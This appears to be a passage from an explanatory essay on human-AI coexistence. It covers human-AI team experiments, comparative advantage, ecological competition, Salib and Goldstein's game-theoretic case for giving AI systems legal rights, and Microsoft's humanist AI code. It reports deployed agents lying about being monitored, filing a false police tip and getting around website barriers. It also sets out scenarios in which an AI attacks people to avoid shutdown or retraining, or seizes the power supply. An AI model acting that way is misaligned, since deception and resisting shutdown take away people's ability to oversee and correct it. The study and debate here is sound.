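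The false denial is harder to explain this way, because lying about the monitoring didn't obviously help finish the task. OpenAI said the two cases might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The false police tip doesn't clearly fit either description. Some cases should stay unclassified until someone can show what led to them.

Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation that found the agents in the attack on Hugging Face calling themselves "the swarm" and "the collective", with strong pressure to conform to the group's norms, even to the point of dying bravely for it. This resembles the group loyalty seen in the laboratory, except that nobody had assigned these groups. But loyalty to a group is different from hatred of outsiders, and the agents kept to their rule against tricking people into helping them.

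That rule may be a clue that agents show more restraint when the people affected are easier to notice. The agents restrained themselves towards people they might have had to deal with directly, much as Wang's agents were fair to recipients they believed were human. People on the other side of a data portal or a police form are much less visible. For example, an agent may see a portal's login page but not the patients whose records are behind it. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving agents the same barrier with and without a reminder of who would be affected. If the reminder made a large difference, the problem would be more that agents fail to notice people than that they disregard them.

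We also can't tell from the published cases how often agents misbehave, because the cases include only what the companies noticed and chose to disclose. Even those disclosures were slow. The Australian government didn't hear about the June Medicare breach until September.

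## Do different abilities make humans and AI partners or rivals?

A doctor and an AI model that make different mistakes could find more tumours together than either would alone. The doctor could also lose her job to the same model. The model might be equally considerate towards her in both cases. Her future depends more on what she and the model can each do, and on who decides how the hospital uses them, than on how the model treats her. This counts against the third step of the two-kinds argument, that how AI treats people determines how humans and AI will coexist.

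### Two readers and 100 scans

Suppose the doctor and the model each judge whether 100 scans show a tumour, and each gets 80 right. If they make the same mistakes, both are wrong on the same 20 scans, and the second reading adds nothing. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 4 scans (20% of 20), both are right on 64, and they disagree on the other 32.

The pair's gain depends on how the hospital settles the disagreements over those 32 scans. Tossing a coin would get half of them right, for a total of 64 + 16 = 80, no better than the doctor alone. Choosing the right side three times out of four would raise the total to 88, and always choosing it would give 96. Even if the hospital has no idea whom to trust, it can use the disagreements to identify which scans need another look. When the doctor and the model agree, they are right on 64 of 68 scans, or 94%.

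This is a good reason to pair a model with a person instead of with another copy of itself. But people and models are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes. A blurred scan is hard for both to read, and a model trained on doctors' past diagnoses will have learned some of their errors.

### Better than a person, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread around their average). But on average it did worse than the better of the two alone.

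| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so the person had to know when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this on different tasks, using the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. When the task was to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

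The reviews appear to have gone wrong because people often misjudged when to trust the AI. By a rough estimate, they took the right side in about 60% of disagreements, assuming that the mistakes were independent and that people never changed an answer the AI agreed with. That is better than guessing, but always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. With the birds, people took the right side about 86% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

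Researchers have put a lot of effort into having AI explain its answers or state how confident it is, but neither made a significant difference on average. Dividing the work might help more. Someone writing a report can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the AI, which may be why combinations did better at creating things. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

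The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and models have become much stronger since. AI probably now does better alone at more tasks, and in the experiments, adding a person to such tasks tended to make the result worse. A grandmaster who overrules a chess engine today will usually make the move worse. People also gained most from AI's help when the AI was better than they were, performing 0.74 standard deviations better than they did alone. The worker therefore has good reason to want the AI, even though its superiority gives an employer who cares only about accuracy a reason to remove the worker.

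Other things matter besides accuracy. A hospital may want a doctor who can answer for a mistake, or who notices that a patient would prefer not to have the operation. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither humans nor AI could do alone, where a partnership may be most valuable.

### Tools, colleagues and constant companions

People who work with AI for a long time can also come to depend on it. Solé and colleagues describe three classes of human-AI pairing, which differ in how capable the AI is, how firmly the person controls it and how much information passes between them.

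In an instrumental pairing, the AI is a tool, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or an older program that helps with decisions. The pairing lasts only while the tool is useful to its owner, who could still sweep the floor by hand if the vacuum broke. Each tool needs supervision, so one person can manage only a limited number.

A cooperative pairing is more like working with a colleague. A language model that helps to write software can do much more without supervision, and delegating to it speeds up the work. This kind of pairing depends on the two sides' goals continuing to overlap, which takes feedback and correction. Solé and colleagues cite research showing that people who rely on such systems shift more of their effort to monitoring and judging. This is worrying because people in the hotel-review experiment were poor judges of an AI that outperformed them.

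In an integrated pairing, a person and an AI share the work of perceiving and deciding, as might happen with a brain implant or a chatbot that someone consults about everything. If the person can still check and correct the AI, close contact lets them fix mistakes quickly, but otherwise mistakes build on each other. Solé and colleagues call this sort of pairing a "humanbot". One example is a lonely person who becomes attached to a chatbot that constantly agrees with them. They stress that this can happen to intelligent people.

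The classes are a proposal, and nobody has measured how common each one is. They do show why it is hard to judge AI by how it treats people, because the chatbot in the last case may be unfailingly kind. Dependence also gives power to whoever owns the system. Someone who can no longer work without a model will pay a great deal to keep it, whether or not the model itself does anything to exploit her.

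### Why a better worker might still hire you

Economists have a well-known reason to think people could find work even if AI did everything better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates it with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even though he takes twice as long. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning he gives up less than she would to do the job.

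The same could be true of people and AI. Suppose that in an hour on its chips, an AI system can do either 10 units of research or, by steering a robot, 5 server repairs. In an hour, a person can do either one repair or a tenth of a unit of research. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 units of research for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of a unit.

They can therefore trade at any price between those two figures. At a price of 1 unit per repair, a person who makes ten repairs in a day earns 10 units of research, ten times what he could have produced himself. The AI saves 2 hours of chip time, which it uses to produce 20 units. It pays the person 10 and keeps 10. If it became ten times better at research, it would give up 20 units for each repair it did itself, so it could pay the person even more.

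A large difference in ability can therefore make trade more valuable, but comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. In the example, the AI was short of time on its chips, which people don't need to live. Suppose it is short of energy instead. A person might use 50 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and transport, while a robot could make the same ten repairs with 5. The AI would then give at most 5 kilowatt-hours for a day's work. The person would be better off with that than with nothing, but couldn't live on it. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their pasture.

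Salib and Goldstein accept this. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that chips will be the main shortage, and that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by, for instance, helping to build fusion reactors. That could happen, but chips run on electricity, and the factories and data centres they need take up land. As companies build more chips, a shortage of chips could turn into a shortage of energy and land.

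### What ecologists know about sharing

Ecologists have studied what happens when two species need some of the same things. In the form that Peter Chesson developed, their rule is that two competing species can coexist if

*κ* < 1/*ρ*

Here *ρ* is how much the species overlap in what limits them, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap, and *κ* is how many times stronger the better competitor is. Two finches that eat mostly the same seeds, with an overlap of 0.9, can coexist only if one is less than about 1.1 times as strong as the other. If one eats mainly large seeds and the other mainly small ones, with an overlap of 0.5, they can coexist even when one is almost twice as strong as the other. The weaker finch survives because it competes mostly with its own kind. When it becomes rare, the remaining birds have plenty of the seeds they prefer, and their numbers recover.

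The phrase "different kinds of intelligence" covers both differences in needs and differences in strength, which the rule treats separately. Differences in needs make it easier for people and AI to coexist, since data centres don't compete with people for wheat, for example, while differences in strength make it harder. An AI system that ran on sunlight in a desert could be far more capable than people without crowding them out, but one that needed their farmland might crowd them out with only a small advantage.

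This is only an analogy, and it has several limits. Nobody has measured *ρ* or *κ* for people and AI. Finches multiply when there is food, whereas people still decide how many copies of a model to run. Finches also can't trade, own land or pass laws, and their needs change slowly, while a company can move its data centres within a few years. And to an ecologist, "coexist" means only that neither species dies out, so a few thousand people living on a reserve would count as coexistence.

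The physicist Frank Wilczek used ecology more loosely and more optimistically. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, Wilczek (2019) expected many kinds of intelligence to coexist for decades, and thought it was a mistake to talk of "us versus them" when AI would be part of society. He counted on people and machines having time to learn from experience how to behave towards each other. He thought AI would take decades, if not centuries, to surpass human intelligence. AI has advanced much faster than he expected, so there may be less time for that learning.

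### Contracts instead of war

People who compete for the same land often reach an agreement. Law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein want the law to make such agreements possible between people and AI. They are concerned with AI systems that can plan, have roughly human ability or above, and have goals that conflict somewhat with ours.

AI systems are currently property. If a system's goals only partly match its owner's, the owner's best option is to shut it down or retrain it, and a system that can plan will expect this. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by doing whatever would stop people from pursuing their own goals.

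| | People leave AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game that students played against GPT-5.2, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, since it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might help a little. If people could still make the AI work for them but had to treat it somewhat better, it might get 1,500 for obeying, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would get 3,500. But this solution is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide. Giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave them with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Respecting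 the right would also leave people with less, so an AI might reasonably doubt that they would do so for long.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because after a war there might be no court left to enforce it. But small contracts could be enforced. If an AI agreed to design a vaccine in return for computing time, either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

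Some evidence for this comes from studies of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the idea more plausible, but both sides were human, and neither could copy itself as an AI could.

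Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic also leaves out the fact that people usually value later gains less than earlier ones. They write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but sometimes no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 gained from a surprise attack. With billions of quick exchanges the discount on each would be much smaller, so the result depends on how patient both sides are and how often they trade. The model also keeps the gain from attacking at 5,000 while trade makes the world richer. An attacker could seize some of that new wealth, though it would lose the other side's labour.

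Even when peace gives the best outcome, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think AI rights would help by signalling that people mean to cooperate.

The obvious objection is that an AI with property could buy weapons, influence or more computing power. They reply that rights make little difference to systems weak enough to control or strong enough to win a war with almost no losses, and that for those in between, the incentive to trade should outweigh the added danger. They would also take away the rights of an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous, and would not give AI systems a right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves. These limits are sensible, but an AI of middling power might soon grow stronger, and it would still have its property.

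Their starting point is also questionable. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating with the students, although no rights or courts protected it. Little was at stake for it in that game, so this is weak evidence about a struggle for survival, but it is a reason not to assume that every AI will attack when it would benefit from doing so.

### People first, by design

Microsoft would rather build AI that never needs to bargain. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its models, based on an approach it calls humanist AI. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that models must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task. The agents did the opposite when they treated barriers on real websites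 as problems to solve.

The code also rejects legal personhood for AI. Microsoft says its models are not conscious, whereas Anthropic's guidelines for Claude leave open whether it might have some moral status. Microsoft's reason is partly practical, as it believes that models trained to imitate consciousness are harder to contain and control, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

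Salib and Goldstein's real disagreement with Microsoft is about whether training will work, since they don't base their proposal on consciousness either. If Microsoft can make a model that accepts shutdown and has no aims of its own, there is nobody to make a contract with and no point in giving the model property. If training fails and the model has other aims, then by Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, a rule that people may shut it down at any time gives it a motive to strike first. Both sides still want people to be able to see what an AI is doing, and neither would let it extend its own powers freely.

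According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, Microsoft calls its code a "north star" but admits that written objectives can't guarantee how a model will behave in new situations. The company had not yet trained any models on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027. It also says it will give up some capability and autonomy in its AI to keep people in control, which may be hard to sustain if its rivals don't do the same. Klowden and Tao point out that competition already pushes organisations to adopt AI before they have weighed the drawbacks.

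The code does not specify which people are in control. It ranks its own rules first, followed by the policies of the business that operates the model and then the wishes of the person using it. A tenant who asks a landlord's AI agent for more time to pay is dealing with a system that the landlord controls.

### The farm and the data centre

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre on a farm and offers three times what the land could earn from crops. A family that owns the farm can sell it and live well, but a family that rents it has to leave. The outcomes differ only because one family owns the land. The company's AI has the same abilities, needs and inner workings in both cases, and it may have negotiated honestly and politely with both families.

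That counts strongly against the third step of the two-kinds argument. Good treatment by AI would not be enough to protect the tenants, and Salib and Goldstein's model suggests that it may not always be necessary, since an AI that cared nothing for people could still remain peaceful if it gained more from trade than from conflict.

People and AI can gain from each other because they have different skills and make different mistakes, and they have less to fight over because their needs differ. But how they divide the gains depends much more on power than on these differences. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and would prefer any peaceful split that gives it more. Now suppose the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%. It can then expect 76%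 from a war and people only 4%, so peace is still better for both, but people might have to accept any share between 4% and 24%. The AI's chance of winning could rise just because it gained control of more power stations, without any change in how either mind works.

Rules can protect the weaker side, but only while someone can enforce them. If people and AI had agreed to split everything equally when their chances of winning were even, the AI could expect to gain 26 percentage points by breaking the agreement once its chance reached 95%. The family that sold its farm has a similar problem, because its money in the bank has value only while other people, or the AI systems that have replaced them, honour it.
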